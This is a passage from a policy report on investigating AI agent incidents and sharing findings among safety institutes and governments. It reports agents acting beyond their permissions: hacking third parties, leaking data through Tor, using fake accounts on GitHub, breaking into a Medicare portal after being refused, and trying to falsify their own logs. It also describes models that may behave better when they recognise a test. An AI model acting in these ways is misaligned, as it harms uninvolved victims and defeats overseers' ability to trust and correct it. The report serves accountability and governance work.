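The inquiry's researchers also could not query OpenAI's research prototype, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. That was a sensible security measure, but it meant nobody could rerun the attack under different conditions to test an explanation.

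The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, for much of the analysis. It made mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

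OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and cut some details about how it had trained and used the prototype. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

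An institute would face the same pressure, perhaps more strongly, because its main job depends on continued access to models. AISI's staff could probably have done this investigation well, and might have added what they already knew about GPT-5.6 Sol from earlier tests. But they would have needed the same invitation from OpenAI, and they had no legal means of getting better terms.

### The British institute investigates its own tests

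AISI had much better access to the evidence in its own incident and could choose its own questions. Its agents acted outside their task between 25 and 28 July. Data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, triggered the alert that exposed them. According to AISI, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and contained the incident within about an hour. They then searched all 122 runs with automated tools and read selected material themselves.

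Before publishing its findings on 4 August, AISI alerted GitHub, where the most serious activity took place, and worked with the software platform to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The rate for each model is more informative than the overall figure of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs. The models may have had different tasks and instructions, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that AISI's setup was not the only cause.

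AISI had complete logs but still could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The answer may depend partly on how Anthropic trained the model, which only Anthropic can examine in full. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's admission, along with a statement from Anthropic that it was conducting its own investigation and looked forward to working with AISI.

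Anthropic and AISI published further analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

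That disagreement affects how to interpret Anthropic's test results. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If Mythos 5.1 can tell a simulation from real work, it could behave considerably worse outside tests than it did in them. A company that had read only Anthropic's explanation might trust the new model too much.

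AISI raised this doubt about a developer whose cooperation it needs, which is good evidence of its independence. According to the headline of eWeek's article, Anthropic also withheld its latest model from British testing before release. President Trump's September request to developers may explain that decision, so calling it retaliation would require further evidence.

### An institute as the cause of an incident

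The institute acknowledged its own part in the incident. It had left internet access open to help agents download tools, and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and some instructions contained errors that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of 10 runs with faulty instructions. AISI adds that these errors are not the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

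These admissions should increase other countries' trust in AISI's reports, but they also weaken its claim to be an authority on containment. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post the day after the disclosure that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse result.

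AISI's lapse is harder to excuse because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity. The agents were in a hacking test that gave them internet access from the start. AISI describes its settings as common practice among those who test frontier models, which is probably true. So if the British government had asked AISI in late July to judge OpenAI's precautions, the institute would have been assessing practices similar to its own.

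Any body that tests agents' hacking skills faces some version of this problem, because agents need realistic conditions to show what they can do, and those conditions make it easier for them to reach real people. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, changed its network controls and monitoring with support from the NCSC, and resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

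The institute still decided what to investigate, wrote the report and chose when to resume testing. The NCSC helped with the changes, but it belongs to the same government. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI calling the matter "a serious security incident". AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. AISI and METR were still working out the scope of the review on 4 August, and XenoSpectrum described the review in late October as a future step.

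METR is a credible reviewer because it has published uncomfortable findings about OpenAI and about its own security. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models, and that in May they had probed its systems. It also said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. But METR runs the same kind of tests as AISI, so it too may be inclined to excuse common practice. The review would be more convincing if METR chose the scope and AISI had no right to edit the review.

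The Network could adopt a rule that when an institute's test causes an incident, an institute in another country leads the inquiry. Canada's could investigate Britain's, for example, with full access to its logs. The cost would be modest, and the members would learn whether they can investigate together when nobody can blame a developer for withholding evidence. A hub would also need to accept complaints about institutes, since the owner of a website damaged by a government test would have good reason not to report it only to that government.

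### The Commission's questions

The European Commission began its inquiry on 29 August with written requests asking developers about their models' safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the break-ins. By 24 November each company had received two requests and replied, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), a French news report. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they had affected Europe and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since.

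These requests are a step before a formal investigation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has published no findings about either company.

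The Act's exemption for research and testing may decide how far the Commission gets. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission says the Act applies once a model leaves its test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe another possible argument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would let the Commission focus on what the developers did before the agents escaped, when they chose the safeguards.

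The Commission can reasonably say that OpenAI had a continuing duty to manage GPT-5.6 Sol's risks, because Sol is on the market. But METR and Redwood found that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has a much better argument that the exemption covers the prototype, which accounted for the rest.

If the Commission succeeds, it could ask how training produced the behaviour, a question OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood inquiry. But a regulator mainly wants to establish whether a company broke its duties, and the company's lawyers will probably answer with that in mind. Their replies may therefore contain less speculation about causes than METR and Redwood's researchers heard in conversation, though such speculation is often useful early in an investigation.

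| | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | AISI on its own tests | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI | All its own logs | Written replies from the companies |
| Access to the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype | The models it tested | Legal power to evaluate; no evaluation announced |
| Independence | Unpaid, but OpenAI limited the scope and could redact | Judged its own conduct | Independent of the companies, but facing American political pressure |
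| Power to insist | None | None over developers | Binding requests, backed by fines |
| Main result | Why and how the agents cooperated | Which models acted, how often and under what settings | None published |
| Main gap | How training produced the behaviour | When the agent knew its actions were real | Whether the Act covers the tests |
| First public findings | 44 days after the attack ended | 7 days after discovery | None by early December |

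The AI Office could ask another institute to help interpret the replies, and could arrange this through its seat in the Network without a new law. But developers might speak less freely to those experts if their answers could lead to a fine.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September. Kara acknowledges that voluntary investigations such as the one at OpenAI produced concrete lessons, but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Kara also points out that the EU's rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor regular sharing of lessons across the industry. The table lists GovAI's seven recommendations, each beside a 2026 case where it might have helped.

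| Recommendation | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Agents gained control of OpenAI's internal software store before the July attack |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known break-ins began in tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them |
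| Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent acted | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Many transcripts from the attack lacked small parts of the agents' activity |
| Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it |
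| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | OpenAI reported that it had shut down the prototype's family, then found another copy running |

The recommendation on preserving data would probably help most for the least money. Developers already store much of this information, and investigators cannot examine records that no longer exist. But preserved data is of limited use if investigators cannot access it. OpenAI apparently still has the prototype in encrypted form, but METR and Redwood could not use it. A rule could require developers to keep a model that has caused a serious incident and to run it for investigators on isolated machines under agreed security conditions.

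Independent investigations would be more expensive and harder to organise. METR and Redwood needed only three people, but few others have their experience, and several incidents overlapped in 2026. A law would have to set a threshold high enough that investigators were not sent to every minor escape, and specify who chooses them. If developers made the choice, they could favour people who agreed to narrow questions. An institute could choose or supply the investigators, which would give it a central part in an inquiry without making it a regulator.

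Institutes' own tests can also cause incidents. In July, AISI ran a model that Anthropic had trained, with its safeguards turned off by agreement, and the agent acted against people who had no connection to either organisation. A reporting duty that covers evaluations should state whether the developer, the tester or both must report, because otherwise each might leave it to the other.

A safe harbour would make developers more willing to talk, but it could protect a company that deserved a penalty. GovAI suggests piloting the idea, which seems right because nobody yet knows how much more open developers would be. Aviation has long dealt with the same conflict by keeping accident investigation separate from enforcement.

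### The aviation model and its limits

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate air accidents together. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, or hands all or part of it to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative, who can bring technical advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Representatives may examine the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions and comment on the draft report. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability.

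The crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 shows how the rules work in practice. Ethiopia led the investigation, French experts extracted the flight recorder data at its request, and American investigators took part because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. The Americans thought the final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. They also objected to how Ethiopia had handled their comments, and they published those comments on their own. The countries did not reach agreement, but all of them had seen the evidence.

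These rules would have put Australia in charge of investigating the Medicare breach, and its AI Safety Institute could have led the technical work. The United States could have sent a representative from CAISI, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and OpenAI's logs would have been part of the shared evidence. A country without a laboratory could use the provision for handing over an investigation. For example, if an AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank, Kenya could ask Britain's institute to do the analysis but keep formal charge of the case.

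*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI, aviation, civilian nuclear power and some biological research as "security-critical" sectors and proposes a compulsory incident regime. The regime would apply after a model is deployed, so it might not have covered a prototype that OpenAI used only in tests.

The comparison also fails at a more basic level because the evidence is held in different places. After a crash, the investigating country usually has the wreckage and the recorders on its own territory, so the manufacturer's country has a strong incentive to cooperate. After an AI agent breaks into a system, the victim's country has some access logs, while the developer's country has the model and the transcripts. Australia could therefore offer OpenAI very little in exchange for its evidence.

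Aircraft also carry recorders that meet common technical standards and can survive a crash. AI developers have no such standard, and the July agents showed that an agent may try to falsify its own record. Investigators would want a second log that the agent could not reach, preferably one that another organisation kept.

Annex 13 relies on each country having an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. The American authority, the National Transportation Safety Board, can subpoena American companies, but CAISI can't. If the United States signed a version of Annex 13 for AI, it could still send a representative with nothing to share because a developer had declined to provide information.

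It can also be hard to tell which countries should take part. If a British company adapts a Chinese model, rents a server in Ireland and loses control of an agent that breaks into the Kenyan bank, the damage occurs in Kenya, but China, Britain and Ireland each have a different part of the evidence. If the Chinese developer released the model's weights, it may not even know that the British company used them. Air investigators, by contrast, can usually trace an aircraft's manufacturer and operator from its registration.

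Aviation authorities can also ground an aircraft, which gives them leverage over its manufacturer. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the Ethiopian crash, and Boeing had to satisfy them before the plane could return to service. A government could similarly restrict a released AI model if its law allowed. The threat would mean little to the developer of a prototype, because a prototype has no customers.

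AI incidents are easier to analyse than air crashes in one respect, because investigators can run a preserved model through the same task as many times as their budget allows, changing one thing at a time. That makes access to the model more important than any physical evidence is in aviation. Aviation's practice of separating investigation from blame would also suit an advisory institute much better than a regulator.

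### A practical test

The planned review of AISI would provide useful evidence if METR disclosed who set the review's scope, what records METR received and whether AISI changed the text. A review on AISI's terms would suggest that institutes want the same protection as developers when they are investigated.

The EU inquiry will show whether legal power produces better explanations, especially about the prototype's training. If the Commission gets a full account of that training and can describe it publicly, even in general terms, regulators will have a good claim to lead on serious incidents. If OpenAI succeeds in using the research exemption, the Commission will have little more evidence about most of the agents than an institute could have obtained by asking.

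Governments could also test the institutes on the records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has already collected the transcripts and shown them to outsiders once. It could give AISI and another institute the same data under the same security rules, but let each choose its own questions and work separately. If their explanations matched and added something METR and Redwood had missed, the case for using institutes as investigators would be much stronger. If the institutes disagreed because they had used different methods, the Network would know which methods to agree on before the next incident.

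That trial would not show whether a developer cooperates when the facts are new and embarrassing. To find out, an institute could send the developer a short request within a day of the next cross-border incident, asking it to preserve the transcripts, keep a copy of the model and name someone who can answer questions. The institute should then publish how long the developer took to give each answer and what it refused.

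## Whether governments let institutes share what they know

An institute that has worked out why an agent broke into a server may still be unable to tell anyone abroad. Supporters of an institute-led hub expect findings to circulate among all ten members of the Network, while sceptics expect developers and governments to keep the useful details among a few allies. Events in 2026 mostly support the sceptics about details, although general warnings could have been shared much more widely than they were.

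### Why an institute may hold back

Institutes get much of their information from developers, and some of it is a trade secret. An agent's transcript can reveal how the developer trained the model and which tools the agent had. OpenAI cut some details of this kind from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. If AISI sent a full transcript to the other nine members, OpenAI would have to trust nine more organisations to keep it safe.

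Other findings could help an attacker. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. Two OpenAI models took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. These figures are public, as is the NCSC's advice to revisit risk assessments. A full record of the commands the models typed would be far more useful to a criminal than to a manager assessing risk.

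But leaving out detail can mislead the recipient. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. A foreign institute that received only the success rate would probably overestimate the danger to real companies.

Governments may also classify a finding on national security grounds. They can then share it only with people who have security clearance and with allies who have a suitable agreement. Because the NSA runs the American classified tests, CAISI may not be allowed to share the results that foreign partners most want.

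Even when no rule forbids sharing, an institute may stay silent about an incident because it wants the developer to let it test the next model. A developer that read about its own embarrassing incident in a foreign newspaper could easily share less with the institute next time.

### A scheme with three tiers

Lara Thurnherr of King's College London weighed these risks in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a 2025 paper based on research from her GovAI fellowship. She argues that the British and American institutes would gain from sharing some information with the Network. Common standards would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would show other governments that countries with leading developers take their responsibility seriously, and members could avoid repeating one another's work.

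She sorts information by asking whether it could include a developer's trade secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither is a clear yes but at least one is uncertain, they should decide case by case.

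| Tier | Kinds of information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute, standards for tests and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of incidents | Low risk, and it helps members work in compatible ways |
| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, test results for models already on the market | Useful to members, but the details could upset a developer or help someone misuse a model |
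| Trusted partners only ("High Trust") | Reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, access to unreleased models and their test results, model weights and training secrets | A leak could help someone steal a model or give a rival country an advantage |

AISI's publication of the Zero Energy results fits the middle tier. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model but published its findings about two weeks after the release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. The Prime Minister saw the findings earlier. Publishing after release lowers the risk of revealing a developer's plans to its competitors, but other countries then learn about a model's abilities when their citizens may already be using it.

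Thurnherr puts information about incidents in two of her tiers. She would have institutes share definitions by default, including how much damage an event must cause to count as an incident and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. Agreeing on these definitions would make an international reporting system easier to build. She puts detailed incident reports in the most restricted tier because they could expose weaknesses at a developer, and she doubts that the Network in its current state is the best forum for them. She says the institutes could perhaps share less detailed versions.

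This is a problem for anyone who wants the Network to circulate full incident reports, but Thurnherr's category was meant for attacks on developers, such as the theft of a model. In the best-known incidents of 2026, a developer's own agents attacked someone else, so the reports also contained the victims' secrets. An unrepaired flaw in a small company's server would hardly threaten national security, but the company would not want ten governments to circulate the details. A third question, about harm to the victim, would cover such cases.

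The scheme could also take more account of timing. Thurnherr treats test results differently before and after a model's release, and the same reasoning applies to software flaws. A description of a flaw that helps attackers at first may mainly help defenders a few days later, once a patch is available and users need to know why they should install it.

She describes her categories as provisional and says researchers should divide them further. She also warns that the British and American institutes could lose their information advantage, which she attributes partly to their being in the same jurisdictions as leading developers. Within two years, AISI learned that its location guaranteed little.

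### What OpenAI's email could have told others

OpenAI's email to Services Australia about the Medicare portal is a good test of the scheme because journalists have published much of its text. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the description of the break-in, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the opening and the offer of help. In the table, each part of the email is placed in a tier using Thurnherr's two questions and the extra one about the victim. These placements are judgements, and an Australian official might reasonably change some of them.

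| Part of the email | Tier | Who could have received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's model got into a government statistics service through its public interface | Share by default, without the service's name | All Network members, India and any other government with similar services |
| The model read program files and settings, listed files and created a test file | Case by case | Institutes and cyber agencies that could search for similar traces |
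| The way the model made the server carry out instructions | Trusted partners until the repair, then case by case | Allied cyber agencies, the software's maker and its other users |
| OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or kept access | Case by case until Services Australia had checked it | The same partners, then the public |
| The supporting evidence that OpenAI offered to provide | Trusted partners only | The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's institute and perhaps one foreign institute |

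The incident in the first row could have become a warning of three or four sentences. It would have described how an agent looking for public statistics broke into a government data service after being refused, and advised other governments to search the logs of similar services. OpenAI might have objected to being named, but embarrassment would not have made its name a trade secret, and the warning would have been useful without it.

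Australian officials announced the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. If Australia's institute had circulated a general warning on 19 September, the day it heard about the breach, other governments would have had it four days before the public announcement. A warning on 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the weakness, would have reached them eight days before. The agent had finished its task in June, so a warning would have helped governments find old intrusions more than stop new ones.

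Some of the people who should have been warned first were in Australia. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents had also found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and used specially written queries to learn about the structure of a fire-history database in New South Wales. Sharing information with state governments would have been a sensible place to start, because it raises few of the problems of sharing with foreign governments.

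By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a later TechRadar article. Each organisation could see only what had happened to its own systems. An institute with all the notifications could look for patterns, such as whether agents break into statistics services more often than other sites, and publish them without naming anyone. OpenAI could do this analysis too, but an institute could add notifications from other developers.

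Developers wanted secrecy, and so did a government agency. Services Australia wanted a say in what OpenAI published about Medicare. A government that has just discovered a vulnerability in its own system has good reason to delay disclosure, but it may also be avoiding bad publicity, and a foreign partner would find it hard to tell which reason explains the delay.

### The dispute over British access

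In the first half of 2026 Britain had unusually early access to American models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

By then the American government had already begun restricting foreign use. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it had to take both down for all users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). When the department lifted the ban some weeks later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved organisations in the United States. AISI still got access to the model, since it ran Mythos 5 in the July tests that caused its own incident.

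AISI did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

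Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said that the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI had tested Astra before its release, which would be consistent with the policy if American agencies had tested it first.

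Two days earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York. Burnham used the trip to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Burnham wanted a single set of global principles and that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while the government played down its effects.

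Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the change followed lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time since Politico's report, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

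Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. ITPro reported that in a speech the same day he called foreign control of important technology a question of national security and "democratic power".

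### A hub that depends on one country's companies

The White House interrupted AISI's work by asking two companies to wait, and at least one of them apparently did. It did this without giving AISI an order or breaking an agreement with Britain. If the Network had been running an incident hub, its other nine members could have voted unanimously for access and still not received the models.

The request covered unreleased models, and incident reports may be easier to share. OpenAI told the European Commission about an incident before making it public in July, and it wrote directly to Services Australia in September. No public evidence shows that the White House asked a developer to hide an incident from a foreign institute in 2026. This is the best reason to think a hub could still receive reports during a dispute over testing.

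But the official's explanation would apply even more strongly to some incidents. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California by exploiting a flaw in software that both American and British hospitals use. American officials could reasonably want to protect their own hospitals before ten governments received a description of the flaw. British hospitals would remain exposed in the meantime, and AISI would not know what to warn them about. A 17-day delay, though tolerable for a routine evaluation, would be far too long for such a warning.

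A British hub would also face a conflict between receiving information and passing it on. If the US government hesitates to let AISI see a model, it will probably hesitate more if AISI plans to share the results with the whole Network. AISI could get better access by promising to keep American material to itself, but it would then be a poor hub because it couldn't pass that material on to the other institutes.

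The hub could reduce this dependence by collecting more evidence from victims. Services Australia's logs were in Australia, and the White House could not have asked OpenAI to withhold them. But investigators could not tell from the logs alone why the agent acted as it did.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI develop strengths that do not depend on early access, such as research into how to identify AI agents, verify them and trace their actions. That work would suit a hub, because victims that could identify an agent's developer from their own logs would not have to wait for the developer to come forward. They also note that several other institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. But they warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and running an incident desk would add to their workload.

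Britain has looked for other partners too. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's evaluation of Mythos, and that the work should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. These partners could share staff, methods and evidence from victims, but they could not replace American developers' records.

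### What the bilateral agreements cover

Two governments that trust each other can agree to share information they would not send to ten. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026, less than four weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing expertise on AI capabilities, risks and testing, conducting joint research and supporting the Network. The British announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds staff exchanges and work on how AI could assist cyberattacks, but neither document mentions incidents.

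A similar agreement from March, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), gives each side 30 days to name contacts and both sides 180 days to write a joint work plan. The contacts would be useful in an incident, but the text does not require them to answer at night or to warn each other of anything.

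Under clause 5.1, the memorandum does not authorise the sharing of security-classified information. A company's email has no government classification when it arrives, so Australia could probably have sent OpenAI's message to Canada unless an official had already classified it. The partners expect each other to keep material confidential, but a recipient that intends to disclose it only has to try to give reasonable notice. The cyber agencies' Traffic Light Protocol is stricter because it requires the sender's permission. The memorandum does not legally bind either country.

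Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership in October, after the Medicare breach and the dispute over access. According to the text published by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on compatible security standards, improve information-sharing and hold regular exchanges about frontier models, possibly with coordinated evaluations. The part on information-sharing includes "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades.

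| Agreement | What it provides on incidents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Nothing specific, but the partners may add areas of cooperation | Does not authorise sharing classified information |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Nothing in the published aims | Covers research and testing |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | No explicit duty, though "sensitive reporting" could include incidents | Sensitive reports may go through Five Eyes channels |

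The October text is the closest of the three to an arrangement for incidents. Five Eyes channels already carry secret material, and the people who use them have clearance. The United States is also a member, so American officials have less reason to fear that Britain will pass their secrets to someone they did not choose. An AISI analyst could probably put far more detail into a report for the Canadian government than into one for the whole Network.

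### Who is left out

Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In January a British minister told Parliament that the Network included Commonwealth countries "such as Canada, Australia and Kenya" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Of those three, only Canada and Australia can receive sensitive reports through the Five Eyes.

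Singapore is in the same position, although its institute helped lead the Network's first joint test. It has more technical staff to interpret a short warning, and it could negotiate its own agreements. India has an institute but is outside both groups. Its national cyber response team could still receive warnings through the cyber agencies' networks, but Indian researchers would have no regular place to ask what an agent had done in someone else's tests. A country with no institute would depend on its cyber team, the press or a direct message from the developer, which might go to a public inbox, as one did in Australia.

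This exclusion could also harm the Five Eyes countries. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system in Nairobi through a flaw that Britain and Canada learned about from an earlier incident, and nobody had warned the hospital. Kenyan investigators then find logs that show a new technique, but they have little reason to send them to governments that kept the first warning to themselves. The Five Eyes would miss evidence about an agent that might attack their own hospitals next.

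Each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak, so supporters of sharing warnings with only a few partners can fairly argue that a warning to everyone would contain almost nothing. Institutes could instead send a full warning to a few partners and a shorter one to everyone else, as cyber agencies do, provided that someone wrote the shorter version promptly, without waiting for the full investigation to end.

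### A protocol and an exercise

The Network could find out how much its members are willing to share by writing a protocol for incident reports. It would need to specify:

- which parts of a report every member receives, and within how many hours
- who decides about the remaining parts, and by when
- when a restriction ends, for example after the repair of a flaw
- how developers give consent in advance, through their testing agreements
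- what a member must tell the others if its government blocks a report

The last point would let the other members know that information was missing, so they could look elsewhere instead of assuming there was no problem. It would not force any government to share.

The members should then try the protocol in an exercise. It could simulate an American developer's agent breaking into a Kenyan ministry through software that Canada and Singapore also use. The organisers would hide traces of the agent in copies of each country's logs. Canada would receive the full report, and Kenya and Singapore only the short version. Halfway through, someone playing an American official would ask the developer to stop sharing for 17 days.

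If the Kenyan and Singaporean teams found the traces within a day or two, a hub could serve all its members without sending secrets to all of them. If they failed while the Canadians succeeded, the short version would lack enough detail, and urgent warnings should probably go through cyber agencies and bilateral channels. If everyone's work stopped when the developer did, the members would need better evidence from victims before they could promise a hub.

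The institutes could first run a smaller test on the quoted passages of OpenAI's email, which are already public. Each institute would sort the passages into the three tiers on its own, then compare its answers with the others'. This would take an afternoon and would show which disagreements the protocol needs to settle, such as a passage that Canada would circulate but Japan would withhold.
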